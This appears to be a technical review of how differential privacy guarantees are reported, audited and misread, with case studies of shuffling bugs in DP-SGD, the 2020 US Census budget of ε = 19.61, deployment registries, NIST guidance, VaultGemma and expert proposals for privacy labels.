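Audits that use planted records (canaries) and examine only the final model usually give estimates of ε far below the formal value. Modi and colleagues trained image classifiers with ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each audit used 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. The researchers repeated the audits with a filter that drops, on every pass through the data, the five records in each class with the most extreme gradients. They proved that the filter leaves the formal guarantee unchanged.

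| Canary | MNIST (digits) | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Some of the difference from 10 arises because the estimate and the guarantee are on different scales. In the example with μ = 1, the best possible attack at a 1% false-positive rate gives an ε of 2.2, while the conventional figure is 4.38. Modi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the Gaussian curve, but many published comparisons do not. Both figures should be reported on the same scale, such as μ or the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate.

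An optimistic explanation for the rest is that a large ε protects well in practice. The formal guarantee assumes an attacker who sees every update, but most real attackers see only the finished model. Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that hiding the intermediate models can greatly improve privacy in some settings. The Google results also give some support, since noise too small to give any useful guarantee still reduced the measured leakage considerably.

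The other explanation is that the attacks are weak. The same Google experiment also supports this, since an audit using only the older canaries would have missed leakage that the new ones revealed. Annamalai and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a system they knew leaked more than its stated guarantee allowed. The stated ε was 1, but an attacker who controlled all the records showed that the true ε was at least 4.06. An attacker who could insert only one record's gradient, leaving the rest of the data natural, measured less than 1, so an audit using only that attack would have missed the violation.

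A low estimate is therefore consistent with good protection but does not prove it. The case for a large ε would be stronger if someone proved a lower bound on the errors of an attacker who sees only the final model, for the kinds of networks people train in practice.

### When the code shuffles and the accountant does not

Privacy accounting for DP-SGD usually assumes Poisson sampling, which draws each batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, as Abadi and colleagues did. Graphics processors work best with batches of a fixed size, and drawing random records from a very large dataset is slow. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) focuses on shuffling because practical implementations use it. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), it is common practice to shuffle but report ε as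 if the batches were Poisson samples.

Poisson sampling and shuffling leak information differently. If a pass through the data consists of 100 batches and the sampling rate is 1%, a record has a 37% chance of never appearing in that pass under Poisson sampling, but it appears exactly once with shuffling. The attacker can also make the target's batch stand out. Suppose each batch has 100 records, every other record contributes −1 to the sum, and the target contributes +1. Before noise, the batch with the target sums to −98, a batch with a blank in the target's place sums to −99, and the others sum to −100. With shuffling, the attacker knows that one batch must differ, so she only has to tell whether it differs by 2 or by 1.

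Annamalai and colleagues audited this worst case for 101 settings from two published projects, one by De and colleagues on images and one by Li and colleagues on language models. De and colleagues reported shuffling, and Li and colleagues' code shows that they shuffled too. Two thirds of the settings had a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | Reported ε | Lower bound from the audit |
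|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

In the last row, the factor e^ε rises from 20 to more than 300,000. These audits show that the reported guarantees are false. They do not show that anyone could extract data from the published models, because they used a simplified version of DP-SGD that adds noise to fixed numbers chosen by the attacker. Audits of real training also found gaps when the attacker could insert one gradient per batch. For a small classifier of clothing images with a stated ε of 1, the estimate was 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, which does not reveal a violation.

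Some code shuffles incorrectly, which increases the privacy loss further. At a stated ε of 0.1, the estimated ε was 0.29 when records were shuffled only within blocks of 1,000, and 1.00 when batches were formed first and then their order was shuffled. Annamalai and colleagues searched public repositories for code that trains models without privacy and found the second mistake in 290 files, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled correctly.

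A richer summary can't correct this error. The trade-off curve, ρ and μ all come from the same accountant, so they would describe a different algorithm from the one that was run. For example, the value μ = 1.57 for De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run was calculated on the assumption that batches are independent. The true figure may be close to it, since the largest gap the audits found for CIFAR-10 was 2%, but no proof covers the run as performed.

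The remedy is either to use Poisson sampling in the code, as Modi and colleagues did, or to calculate the guarantee for shuffling itself. When Annamalai and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had a tight upper bound for shuffling.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found another mismatch of this kind. Privacy accountants analyse the noisy sum of the gradients, but training code divides that sum by the batch size or the expected batch size. If an extra record changes the divisor, it changes the scale of the noise. Suppose an algorithm uses all 1,000 records at every step, and an extra record reduces the noise by 0.1%. In a model with 10 million parameters, an attacker who subtracts the known gradients can estimate the noise scale to within about 0.02%, which is precise enough to detect the change. With 50,000 records, the change is 0.002%, much smaller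 than the estimation error.

Wang and colleagues found that this leakage grows with the number of parameters. They audited four implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Three used Opacus, Meta's library for private training. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies audits to differential privacy libraries more generally. Audits are well suited to finding such errors because they test the program itself rather than its description.

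### Should a report include measured leakage?

Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to lower the audited ε as well as the formal one. An audit can assume the same access that real attackers have, and the formal bound remains as a safeguard. If a published audit gives a higher ε than the proof allows, readers also learn that the code or the analysis has an error.

People may mistake a low estimate for a guarantee. Modi and colleagues' filter brought most of the estimates in the table above to zero, but it failed against two groups of planted gradients that pointed in opposite directions. Without the filter, the groups cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the estimated ε from 4.43 to 27.26. Both values apply to a whole group, so they do not contradict the formal ε of 10 for a single record. Their Gaussian method gives 27.26 when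 the attack makes no mistakes in 400 runs, whereas counting errors alone could prove only about 4. The attacker must be able to insert gradients, which a company that trains its own models can usually prevent.

Empirical figures also go out of date when someone invents a better attack, whereas a proven guarantee still holds. HAMP, an earlier defence with no formal guarantee, trains a model on softened labels and scrambles its confidence scores without changing its predictions. Other researchers attacked it by checking whether the model still gave the right label for 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image. When Modi and colleagues repeated this attack, it detected 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

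"Empirical ε" has no standard meaning either. In a conventional audit, it is a cautious lower bound. One method in PrivacyGuard calculates a confidence interval at each threshold and reports the highest upper end. Two teams could therefore publish very different figures for the same attack, and a figure is almost impossible to interpret without knowing the attacker's access, the type of canary, the number of runs and the statistical method.

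Like accuracy, pooled figures also hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose 30 of the Google audit's 3,000 canaries were completely exposed and the other 2,970 perfectly protected. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker would detect 2% of members, which corresponds to μ = 0.27. Even the researchers' estimator, which searches for the most revealing threshold, would give a μ of only about 1.27, just below their level of concern.

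Modi and colleagues' filter discards up to 10% of the training data, chosen for being unusual, and unusual records are more likely to come from small groups. They found that the effect on minorities was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

An audit that uses typical records can reassure typical people, but it provides little evidence about the outliers whom per-example accounting identifies as the most exposed. An organisation that publishes an audit should therefore use its strongest canaries, report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and give separate results for small groups with enough records to measure. The Google researchers treat a clean audit as necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD for sensitive data.

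## The 2020 US Census and its reported ε of 19.61

The best-documented case of a reported (ε, δ) pair causing alarm is the 2020 US Census. In June 2021 the Census Bureau announced a privacy budget of ε = 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts. Read literally, this means that one person's answers could multiply the probability of some outcome by about 330 million. Researchers have since calculated much lower limits on an attacker's success for the same data and noise.

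### The data and the noise

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would identify a person's answers. Another law, Public Law 94-171, requires it to give the states population counts for drawing electoral districts. These redistricting data, released on 12 August 2021, include counts by race and voting age for areas as small as a census block. About 5.9 million blocks have residents, and many have only a few.

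The Bureau had protected the 2010 tables mainly by swapping records between blocks. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, recount that the Bureau announced in 2017 that it would switch to a method based on differential privacy because the risk of disclosure under swapping was too high. The new system, the TopDown Algorithm, adds random noise to counts at each level of geography, from the nation down to the block. The noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The algorithm then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones.

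*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), the Bureau's technical paper, explains that the privacy accounting uses zCDP, whose single parameter ρ adds up across queries. For each query, ρ is the squared sensitivity divided by twice the noise variance. In a table that counts adults and children, replacing one person's record can lower one count by 1 and raise the other by 1, so the squared sensitivity is 2. If that table gets ρ = 0.01, the noise needs a variance of 100, which means each count is typically off by about ten people. Each person lives in only one block, one county and one state, so the budgets add up across the levels of geography but not across the millions of blocks.

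The total was ρ ≈ 2.63, made up of ρ ≈ 2.556 for the data on people and ρ ≈ 0.075 for the data on housing units.

### How 2.63 became 19.61

The Census Bureau (2021) announced on 9 June that the total budget was ε = 19.61, made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. The announcement gave no δ and did not mention ρ. Terada and colleagues later traced the figures through the Bureau's budget documents and published code. The code converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, using the tighter formula of Canonne, Kamath and Steinke described earlier.

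| | People | Housing units | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2.556 | 0.075 | 2.631 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, converted from the ρ above | 17.14 | 2.47 | 17.44 |
| ε in the announcement | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The announced total is the sum of the two rounded values of ε. Adding the unrounded values gives 19.618, which would round to 19.62. The Bureau's budget document lists 17.44 as the combined figure. In April 2021, the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* gave two test budgets as the pairs (10.3, 1.9) and (4.0, 0.5). The totals that people quoted for them, 12.2 and 4.5, are also sums of the two values.

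Adding the ε values overstates the total because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ when ρ is small. The housing data account for under 3% of the total ρ. Their ρ converts to an ε of 2.47 on its own, but adding it to the ρ for the data on people raises ε by only 0.29. The announced figure is still a valid bound, since any mechanism that satisfies ε = 17.44 also satisfies ε = 19.61 at the same δ.

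Correcting the sum would have done little to calm critics, since e^17.44 is still about 38 million. Even an exact calculation for continuous Gaussian noise with the same ρ gives ε ≈ 16.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The value is this large mostly because δ is so small.

### Who read the figure as weak protection

News reports presented ε as a simple scale. A story carried by News Center Maine described it as a dial, with more privacy at low settings and more accuracy at high ones, and noted that 19.61 was significantly higher than earlier settings. Terada and colleagues cite two papers that raised questions about the privacy protection, Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022) and Kenny and colleagues (2023).

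JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the US government, made the argument in the most detail. Its *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), which the Bureau had requested, considers an attacker who tries to tell two neighbouring datasets apart with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It applies the standard formula to the published (ε, δ) pair, gets a maximum true-positive rate of 0.999999997, and concludes that a guarantee at this level provides "little guaranteed uncertainty".

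The calculation is correct for the (ε, δ) pair, which is all that the formula uses. JASON also warned that the conversion from zCDP was loose and that the real mechanism's limit was lower. It looked for a better pair by converting ρ = 2.63 at many values of δ, and the lowest limit it found was 0.997. It knew of no precise way to calculate the limit directly from zCDP.

The 0.997 matches the result of the simpler zCDP conversion described earlier. With the tighter formula in the Bureau's code, the pair ε ≈ 2.8 and δ = 0.6 lowers the limit to about 76%, though no agency would publish such a large δ.

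### The limits calculated without a pair

In September 2022, Kifer and colleagues, most of them Census Bureau staff, applied Balle and colleagues' method for Rényi bounds to the redistricting data. Terada and colleagues repeated the calculation with the exact budgets.

| Basis for the limit | Highest TPR at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Published pair (19.61, 10⁻¹⁰) | 99.9999997% |
| Correctly combined pair (17.44, 10⁻¹⁰) | 99.999997% |
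| Best pair in JASON's search | 99.7% |
| ρ ≈ 2.63 directly | 69.8% |
| Continuous Gaussian noise with the same ρ | 48.7% |

The 69.8% figure holds for every mechanism with this ρ, including one that uses its whole privacy budget to reveal information about a single person. Kifer and colleagues point out that the TopDown Algorithm instead spreads its budget over many queries. The 48.7% figure accounts for this by treating the noise as continuous Gaussian with μ = √(2ρ) ≈ 2.29.

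Nobody had proved that the Census noise behaves like continuous noise, so Kifer and colleagues tested it by simulation. They first showed that they need only consider neighbouring datasets whose answers differ on as many queries as possible, and that all such pairs are equally easy to tell apart. They then drew a million sets of noisy answers for one dataset and a million for its neighbour, using the actual budget for each query, and applied the best possible test. The test's true-positive rate was 0.49 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.74 at 5% and 0.84 at 10%. Continuous noise gives the same values to two decimal places.

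With a million samples, about 10,000 fall beyond the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, so the estimate should be accurate to within about a percentage point. The simulation is not a proof, and it does not cover false-positive rates of one in a billion. So 48.7% is the better estimate of the noise's actual leakage, but only the 69.8% limit is proven.

Terada and colleagues also express these limits as an operationally equivalent ε, the pure-DP ε that allows the same true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate.

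| False-positive rate | Highest TPR from ρ | Equivalent ε | Highest TPR, Gaussian noise | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

The equivalent ε from ρ falls and then rises as the false-positive rate increases because pure differential privacy limits both kinds of error. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker misses only 3.8% of the people in the data, which under pure differential privacy requires an ε of at least 3.18. Between rates of 1% and 10%, the equivalent ε ranges from 2.93 to 4.25. The same calculation for the pair (17.44, 10⁻¹⁰) gives 17.44 at all three rates.

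Terada and colleagues conclude that people should not judge the protection mainly by the size of 19.61. Kifer and colleagues had already compared reading one point on the (ε, δ) curve to studying an elephant from a single hair. They also explain that the Bureau's privacy team based its recommendations on what different values of ρ would allow an attacker to infer, and calculated the tighter limits only afterwards. The team therefore did not base its recommendations on 19.61, the number that the public debated.

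### Rising budgets before the release

The Bureau described 19.61 as "exponentially higher" than the 12.2 it had tested in April. This is true of e^ε, which rose by a factor of about 1,650, but an attacker's chance of success rose much less. JASON gives δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the earlier conversions too, so the approximate ρ can be calculated from each pair of components. The last column of the table shows the highest true-positive rate an attacker could achieve at a false-positive rate of 1% if the noise is treated as Gaussian.

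| Budget | Announced ε | Limit that JASON gave | Approximate ρ | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021, lower setting | 4.5 | 90.0% | 0.19 | 4% |
| April 2021, higher setting | 12.2 | over 99.999% | 1.09 | 20% |
| June 2021, final | 19.61 | over 99.9999% | 2.63 | 49% |

The final setting more than doubled the attacker's best true-positive rate compared with the higher April setting. Comparing two numbers above 99.999% hides this loss of privacy.

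The Bureau also reported ε = 4.5 for test releases in both May and September 2020, but the two figures were not comparable. The May figure was a pure differential privacy guarantee. By September the Bureau had switched to zCDP, and the figure was converted from a much smaller ρ.

The Bureau made the increases because users needed more accurate data. It had begun in 2018 with a trial at ε = 0.25 in Providence, Rhode Island. The trial gave strong protection but, according to JASON, could not produce satisfactory data. Most of the extra budget in June 2021 went to counts of total population and of race by ethnicity for block groups and larger areas. Enforcing the Voting Rights Act also required accurate data on race for small areas.

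### The later file on demographics and housing

The figures for the redistricting data are easy to confuse with those for another 2020 Census release, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), which researchers have studied in more detail. The DHC has its own budget and many more tables. According to the Census Bureau, which planned to publish it in May 2023, it also repeats the redistricting tables unchanged.

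Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, used trade-off curves to track the privacy loss across the eight levels of geography. They found the protection was stronger than the published guarantee at every level. They also estimated that the Bureau could have reduced the noise variance by 15.08% to 24.82% with nearly the same protection.

That analysis made two simplifications. It assumed that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, whereas the Bureau defines them by replacing one, and it treated the noise as equally large across the combined queries. Su, Su and Wang (2026) removed both simplifications in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*. Each person is involved in 80 noisy releases, from ten sets of queries at each of eight levels. The total noise takes only certain values, so its distribution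 oscillates around the smooth Gaussian curve, and the standard accountants are not precise enough for the extremely small probabilities involved.

The new method writes the distribution of the total as an integral and skips the parts that are provably negligible, which reduces the number of points to evaluate from over a million to 203. One budget allocation now takes about half an hour of processor time instead of roughly 1,000 hours, so Su and colleagues could analyse all 946 different allocations in the file, which has a total budget of ρ = 4.9622. They report the same range of possible noise reductions.

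The analysis shows that the Bureau could have met its announced guarantee with less noise. The published data would then have been more accurate, but they would also have leaked more. The analysis does not show that the protection from the extra noise was worthless, particularly if the announced guarantee was weak.

Gomez and colleagues replicated the 2024 analysis with a budget the Bureau released on 25 August 2022 and obtained μ = 2.702. Their calculation took a few seconds on a laptop instead of more than nine hours on a 96-processor machine. With this μ, an attacker can detect at most 65% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The redistricting data have a different μ, approximately 2.29 under the Gaussian approximation.

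JASON pointed out that calling 19.61 the "global" budget could mislead people, because later files use the same census responses. An attacker can combine all the releases, so a person's total exposure is greater than the figure for any one file.

### What the recalculation leaves open

The Bureau publishes some figures, known as invariants, without noise. These are each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student residences. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that the system as a whole is therefore not differentially private.

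Terada and colleagues' results apply only to neighbouring datasets with the same invariants. An attacker who knows every record except Alice's can tell with certainty whether she was counted in Ohio or Texas by subtracting the other people counted in Ohio from the state's published total. None of the limits above covers this attack, although few attackers could know so much. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) studies census releases that preserve such totals.

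The guarantee treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ by the replacement of one person's record. In the table of adults and children, μ is √2 times as large under this rule as under the removal rule. If that ratio held for every query, μ would fall from 2.29 to 1.62 under the removal rule, and the limit on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% would fall from 49% to 24%, with no change in the data.

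The rule also protects individuals rather than households. If a couple share all the characteristics in the tables, replacing both records can change each count by twice as much as replacing one. The worst-case μ then doubles to 4.59, and the limit rises to about 99%. The household is the more relevant unit when an attacker wants to learn a family's race.

Limiting an attack's true-positive rate to 49% or 70% is much better than letting it reach 100%, but it is not strong protection. On Dong and colleagues' scale, a μ of 2.29 is closer to 3, which is basically not private, than to 1, which is borderline. The CIFAR-10 model trained at ε = 8 had a μ of 1.57, so it was better protected than the redistricting data.

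The attacker's prior confidence also matters. If she starts out 1% confident in a guess about a person, a positive result from a test with a 1% false-positive rate raises her confidence to about 33% under the Gaussian estimate and to at most 41% under the proven limit. If she starts at 50%, her confidence rises to at least 98% under either.

These limits assume an attacker who knows everyone else's record and sees every noisy count, including detailed counts that the redistricting tables do not contain. Little evidence is available on more realistic attacks. JASON cites the Bureau's experiments, in which an attack re-identified 17% of people when the data had no noise and 8.2% at ε = 16. That attack did not account for the noise, so a more careful one might have re-identified more people.

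JASON therefore recommended that the Bureau set standards for acceptable risk, test creative attacks and publish the results. Its examples include measuring how often an attacker can infer the race of someone who differs from most people in their block, or find couples who live together with children. A limit on what a hypothetical attacker can learn does not determine how much of this risk the public should accept. JASON also found that the Bureau had not quantified concrete risks well enough to use them in its decisions.

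## What guidance, registries and experts say should be disclosed

Outside researchers could recalculate the limits for the 2020 census because the Bureau had published its budgets and code. Many organisations publish much less about how they use differential privacy, and no standard specifies what they should disclose. As a result, even specialists can misread a guarantee. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dispute over an urban mobility dataset. The dataset's authors had described the unit of privacy confusingly, other researchers concluded that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and the authors had to publish a clarification.

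### From "expose your epsilons" to a public registry

In a 2019 paper subtitled *Expose Your Epsilons!*, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan called for a public register of differential privacy deployments. They had interviewed 11 people from seven organisations, mainly about ε and the unit of privacy. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025), the register was meant to record values of ε, the assumptions behind each choice, the reasons for it, and whether anyone had checked the process.

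The first widely used list of deployments was a blog post that Damien Desfontaines started in 2021 and maintained alone. It briefly summarises each deployment and gives its privacy parameters. Desfontaines writes that ε is only part of the information needed, and that the privacy unit is another critical part. In 2024 the start-up Oblivious built a prototype registry, which it developed further with OpenDP, an open-source software project at Harvard. The live version opened in September 2025.

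In the same month, Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should host the registry. The proposal aims to help companies agree on good practice, show regulators how a new deployment compares with existing ones, and give companies a reason to make their choices public. NIST accepted comments until 5 December 2025. Howarth, a NIST scientist, later gave a timetable with a revised paper planned for around April 2026 and a NIST registry for around August.

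Nanayakkara and colleagues designed the deployment card, a form an organisation fills in for each deployment. It has three tiers, so an organisation unwilling to disclose everything can still take part.

| Tier | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The data product, who published it, when, and for what use |
| 2 | Also the kind of differential privacy, the unit of privacy, the parameters, and who handles the raw data |
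| 3 | Also the exact rule for neighbouring datasets, any figures published without noise, the accounting method, the mechanisms, any tuning on the raw data, and the reasons for each choice |

The parameters depend on the kind of differential privacy, so an organisation can enter ρ or μ as well as an (ε, δ) pair. A Tier 2 entry is still ambiguous because it can leave out the rule that defines neighbouring datasets.

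The researchers filled in cards for 21 deployments from public documents and reached Tier 3 for only ten. They cite a survey that found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts.

### How practitioners used the registry

Nanayakkara and colleagues then asked 16 practitioners to use the prototype for about an hour each. The participants looked up a deployment they knew, picked out a good deployment and a poor one, planned a new deployment and looked for emerging norms. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, and 14 of them held doctorates, so the results describe well-informed users.

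When participants judged a deployment, they rarely considered its parameters apart from the unit of privacy. Several also asked whether the data product was useful to society and whether it needed differential privacy.

Two participants wanted to see the full privacy profile. One of them, who cared about translating guarantees into attack risks, called a single (ε, δ) pair "a really poor representation" for that purpose and preferred zCDP because a whole profile can be derived from ρ. That profile is only an upper bound, however, so a registry should list the mechanism as well as ρ.

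Participants also used the entries as benchmarks. One said that a lower ε than that of a deployment with similarly sensitive data would be a sign of "doing something right". Another would try to choose parameters among the strongest 5% or 10%. The mathematical critics consider these comparisons unreliable. Two other participants saw a risk that people would copy popular choices instead of good ones.

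Easy comparison could also discourage organisations from contributing. One participant expected critics or regulators to use the disclosed details against the organisation. Another pointed out that an entry reveals that a company holds sensitive data. A third thought that rankings would keep weaker deployments out of the registry. But organisations also face some pressure to disclose more, because participants tended to treat sparse entries as poor deployments, even though the researchers had explained that the tiers measured transparency, not quality.

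To reduce the work, the researchers suggest that privacy software save the details of each run in the card's format. This would also help accuracy, since the program already contains the rule for neighbouring datasets, the mechanism and the accounting method. People would still have to write down the intended use and the reasons for their choices.

### What official guidance covers

The main official guidance in the United States is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in final form in March 2025. It is meant to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. NIST's example is a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database.

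Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and describe common mistakes, which they call privacy hazards. In the drawing NIST published with the 2023 draft, ε is the smallest block, at the top, and data exposure during collection is the largest, at the bottom. NIST explained that an evaluator has to examine every part. For example, publishing statistics with ε = 0.1 does not protect people against a break-in if the company leaves the raw records on an unprotected server.

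The unit of privacy matters as well as ε, and so does who handles the raw data before the noise is added. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the final guidelines for both points.

NIST's guidance gives no simple rule for choosing parameters. When the final version appeared, co-author Howarth said that there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that organisations had to decide each time. OpenDP had noted that the draft did not explain how to choose reasonable parameters or point to public benchmarks. The registry is meant to fill this gap.

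OpenDP credits the draft with discussing several variants of differential privacy besides (ε, δ) and how to convert between them. By contrast, it says ISO/IEC 20889:2018, the international standard on removing identifying information, covers only pure differential privacy. The standard lists Gaussian noise among its mechanisms, although Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy.

### A checklist for machine learning, applied to VaultGemma

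*How to DP-fy ML*, the 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, is more specific. It recommends that people who train a private model report four groups of facts:

1. **The setting.** Who is trusted with the raw data, for example a central service provider, or nobody beyond each user's own device.
2. **What the guarantee covers.** This includes the unit of privacy and the rule for neighbouring datasets. Authors should also say whether the guarantee covers only the final training run or the earlier tuning runs as well, and whether it applies to the finished model alone or to every intermediate update.
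3. **The accounting.** The type of accountant, the assumptions it makes, whether the training code met them, and the resulting (ε, δ) or ρ.
4. **The code.** Where possible, open code that uses standard privacy libraries.

The guide also gives a rough scale for ε, something NIST avoids doing. Values up to 1 count as strong protection, values up to 10 as reasonable, and higher values as weak or no formal protection. The guide does not require authors to publish a trade-off curve.

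VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, is a useful test of the checklist. Google's researchers trained it from scratch with DP-SGD and report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their technical report. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). When preparing the data, the researchers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together.

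The report also addresses the sampling problem that Annamalai and colleagues found in other projects. The accountant assumes Poisson sampling, and the training code used Poisson sampling instead of shuffling the data, padding or trimming each batch to a fixed size. Training ran for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614.

By the checklist's standards, this is a good disclosure. For a single sequence, the (ε, δ) pair alone limits an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate to detecting 7.4% of members. Google published neither a μ nor a curve, and μ would not be an obvious choice. Gomez and colleagues found that μ reliably describes DP-SGD when the noise multiplier is above 2, but the multiplier here is well below that, so anyone using μ would first have to calculate the regret. Publishing the privacy profile would be safer.

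The more important gap is that the guarantee contains no figure for a whole document or a person. If someone's private information appears in five sequences, the group conversion used in the first section turns the pair into ε = 10 and δ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 7.4% to over 99.99%. An attacker could not necessarily detect that person, because the conversion assumes the worst case at every stage, but the published guarantee no longer rules it out. Google's researchers acknowledge that the model may know a fact that many sequences contain, and that protecting whole users would be better where data can be matched to users.

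### What twelve experts want on a label

Dibia and colleagues wanted to design a label for differential privacy, like the nutrition labels on food. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations, with an average of 7.5 years of experience. Five had helped build US government deployments and six had worked on industry ones.

The interviewers showed each expert a food label and one of Apple's privacy labels for apps, then asked what a label for differential privacy should contain, without supplying a list. For each item an expert named, they asked about its normal range and its importance to the general public and to technical users. The counts below therefore add up to fewer than 12. "Yes" includes both "very important" and "somewhat important".

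| Item | Public: yes / no | Technical users: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Unit of privacy | 6 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| δ | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| Who handles the raw data | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Accuracy of the published data | 2 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Results of real attacks | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Mechanism | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Settings such as the clipping bound | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Limits on an attacker's error rates | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

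Only one expert rated the limits on error rates, the format closest to what the mathematical critics want. This is weak evidence against the format, because the interviewers never asked anyone to compare it with ε. Small differences between the other rows also mean little. Ten of the 12 experts joined after emails to the researchers' network and an OpenDP mailing list, and participants recommended the other two.

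The experts agreed more about what discussions leave out. Seven said people often overlook the unit of privacy. One thought a label would force companies to be precise, since a company may say it protects users when it actually protects devices. If the unit is a device, a person with a phone, a tablet and a laptop counts as three users. Five experts found units hard to interpret and compare, especially for DP-SGD.

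### The advice on ε and δ

The experts suggested values of ε from 0.001 to 20. Five described an ε of 4 or less as common or ideal, and several said that industry often uses higher values. The next table shows what an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can achieve at these values. The third column uses only ε and assumes that δ is negligible. The last column assumes Gaussian noise that just satisfies (ε, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy.

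| ε | What experts said about it | Highest TPR from the pair | Highest TPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values below this mean high privacy (one expert) | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | Common or ideal upper limit (five experts) | 55% | 8% |
| 10 | Reasonable upper limit (two experts) | over 99.99% | 37% |
| 20 | Acceptable for data with many dimensions (one expert) | over 99.99% | 87% |

The experts' ideal value of ε = 4 is a weak guarantee when the mechanism is unknown and a fairly strong one for Gaussian noise. Their advice makes more sense if they had mechanisms like Gaussian noise in mind, but readers can't tell which case applies from a label that gives only "ε = 4". One expert warned that ε and δ describe some mechanisms less tightly than others, and wanted the label to name the mechanism for that reason.

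The advice on δ varied more. One expert suggested 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, another suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of records, and a third suggested 1/(n log n). For a million records, the second rule gives δ = 0.001, which is far above the usual ceiling of 1/n, and the third gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Gaussian noise with μ = 1 has ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 0.001, which meets the experts' preferred limit of 4, but ε ≈ 5.4 at δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸, which exceeds it. One expert argued that a public label could omit δ if people agreed on a very small value. Judging by the interviews, they do not agree yet.

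### A label in two layers

Dibia and colleagues proposed a label with a simple first layer for the public and a detailed second layer for specialists. When the interviewers described this design, ten of the twelve experts supported it, and the other two wanted a third layer for people in between, such as demographers. Most of those who commented on placement put ε and the unit of privacy in the first layer, and all four who commented on the algorithm's settings put them in the second.

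They were less sure how to present the items. For the unit of privacy, they preferred a plain sentence. For ε, some wanted the number itself and others a category such as high, medium or low, which one compared to the letter grades on energy labels. Energy grades can be compared because every refrigerator in a class goes through the same test. Grades based on ε would be comparable only if every product used the same δ, unit of privacy and neighbouring rule, and even then they could rank Gaussian and Laplace noise in the wrong order.

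The published prototype uses details from a Wikimedia deployment. The researchers have not tested it with users and do not propose it as a standard.

### Replacing ε or adding context to it

Gomez and colleagues call current reporting practice in machine learning incomplete and potentially misleading, and want μ to become the main figure. Most of the interviewed experts would keep ε as the main figure and add the facts readers need to interpret it. They partly have different readers in mind. Gomez and colleagues write for researchers who compare algorithms, while a label must also serve the public.

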